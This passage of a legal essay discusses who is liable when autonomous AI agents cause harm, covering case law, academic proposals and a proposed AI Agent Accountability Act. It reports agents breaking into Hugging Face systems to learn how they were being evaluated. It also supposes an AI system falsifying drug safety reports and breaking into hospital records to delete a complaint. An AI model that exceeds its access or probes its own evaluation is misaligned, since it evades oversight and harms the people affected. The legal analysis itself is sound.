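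A duty of care is reasonable, but strict liability for hired people is much harder to defend. John Park had the authority to clean up his warehouses, but a courier has no authority to inspect an agent's plans. If couriers could be convicted however careful they were, the careful ones might stop taking this work. The agent could still hire people who were reckless or desperate for money, so the rule might do little to prevent the crime.

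### Who pays when the system cannot

No court could collect a penalty like Volkswagen's from an AI system, and Krook doubts that other punishments would work either. A user could get around a ban on one instance of a model by opening a new chat window, and a ban on the whole model would also punish every copy that had done nothing wrong. Krook discusses a proposal to group each user's agents into an "Algorithmic Corporation" that could hold money and pay fines. The group would be tied to a human with a unique identity, so this would work only if that human could be found.

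Victims who want compensation are better off than prosecutors, because civil courts can treat the system as its user's tool. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, gives the example of *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer to a customer. The Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline to what the chatbot had said. An influential American summary of agency law likewise treats a computer program as the instrument of the person who uses it.

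In a 2021 article, Christian List proposes to settle the question before anyone is hurt. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to function as a moral agent or someone has agreed to take on liability for what it does. At the distributor, the owners could meet the second condition by promising to compensate any patient whom the system's decisions harm.

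Michael Da Silva replies in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022) that neither condition works well. He thinks requiring a moral AI system is too demanding, since nobody yet knows how to build one reliably, and regulators have other ways to check a system's quality. He also argues that an agreement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only by applying independently justified rules about group responsibility.

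A bad agreement shows Da Silva's second point most clearly. Suppose the distributor's owners make the clerk sign a form accepting liability for every report the system prepares. This meets the wording of List's condition, because somebody has agreed to be liable. But the clerk has no control over the system, takes none of the profit and could never compensate an injured patient. Those facts make the agreement unfair, and they also explain why the owners should be liable whether or not they sign anything.

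An agreement can still be useful, because patients know whom to sue and the owners have a reason to think about the risk before they switch the system on. A regulator could prevent forms like the clerk's by specifying who may accept liability and requiring proof that they can pay. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event that October discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents.

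Without such rules, liability tends to shift to whoever has the least bargaining power. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers changed its commercial terms so that business customers are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The provider knows far more about the system than its customers do. A customer could try to pass the liability on to staff in the same way.

How the costs are divided does not change who is to blame. A clerk who knowingly files a false report is just as guilty even if the owners have promised to pay for everything. A clerk who signed the form but had no reason to suspect the report was false is still innocent.

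### The AI Agent Accountability Act

American hacking law has the same difficulty when nobody has a guilty mind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people from intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Keith reports that Soham Mehta, a researcher who described the incident at the October event, said the agents were looking for information about how OpenAI was evaluating them. If nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, a law that requires intent is hard to apply. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences, but that existing law may offer no clear way to impose them.

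On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions:

- Operators would be liable under the hacking law if they knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards.
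- Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them from committing hacking offences.

The bill would hold the people and companies behind an agent liable in place of the missing principal, and would judge developers by their own precautions. Despite the headline, it would not make the agents themselves liable.

The rule for operators is less clear, because in that description the agent has to be reckless. A court would then have to decide whether software can disregard a risk, which brings back the problem of the machine's state of mind. Hawley described the rule differently in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". That version is easier to apply, since courts regularly decide whether people have been reckless.

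Neither description mentions ordinary staff. Murphy spoke of forcing the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison. An employee might still be liable if the word "operator" covers individuals who run an agent at work. Dickinson Wright says the people blamed when an agent causes harm may include the employee who "set it loose", perhaps without telling the company's lawyers or IT department. But the firm is describing the whole chain of people behind an agent, not the bill's definition of an operator.

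The bill would also not cover the distributor's false safety reports, because falsifying a report is not hacking. The bill might apply if the system broke into a hospital's records to delete a doctor's complaint about the drug. The owners, who put the system to work, would be the most obvious operators, and the director might be one too. The clerk, who only takes instructions from the system, does not operate it in any ordinary sense. The technician is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether keeping a system running counts as operating it.

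The bill is not yet law. After a Senate hearing on 30 September, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described it as upcoming and noted that Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The senators said they were announcing the bill in a press release that Targeted News Service reprinted in part, although MeriTalk's headline said they had introduced it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright wrote about what would follow "if it passes" and said no federal statute covered liability for AI agents.

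Existing law can already apply to an employee who deliberately uses an agent to break into a computer, because the employee has the intent that the agent's developer may lack. The same may be true of a technician who learns from the logs that an AI system has entered a hospital's records, and then gives it a new password so it can get back in.
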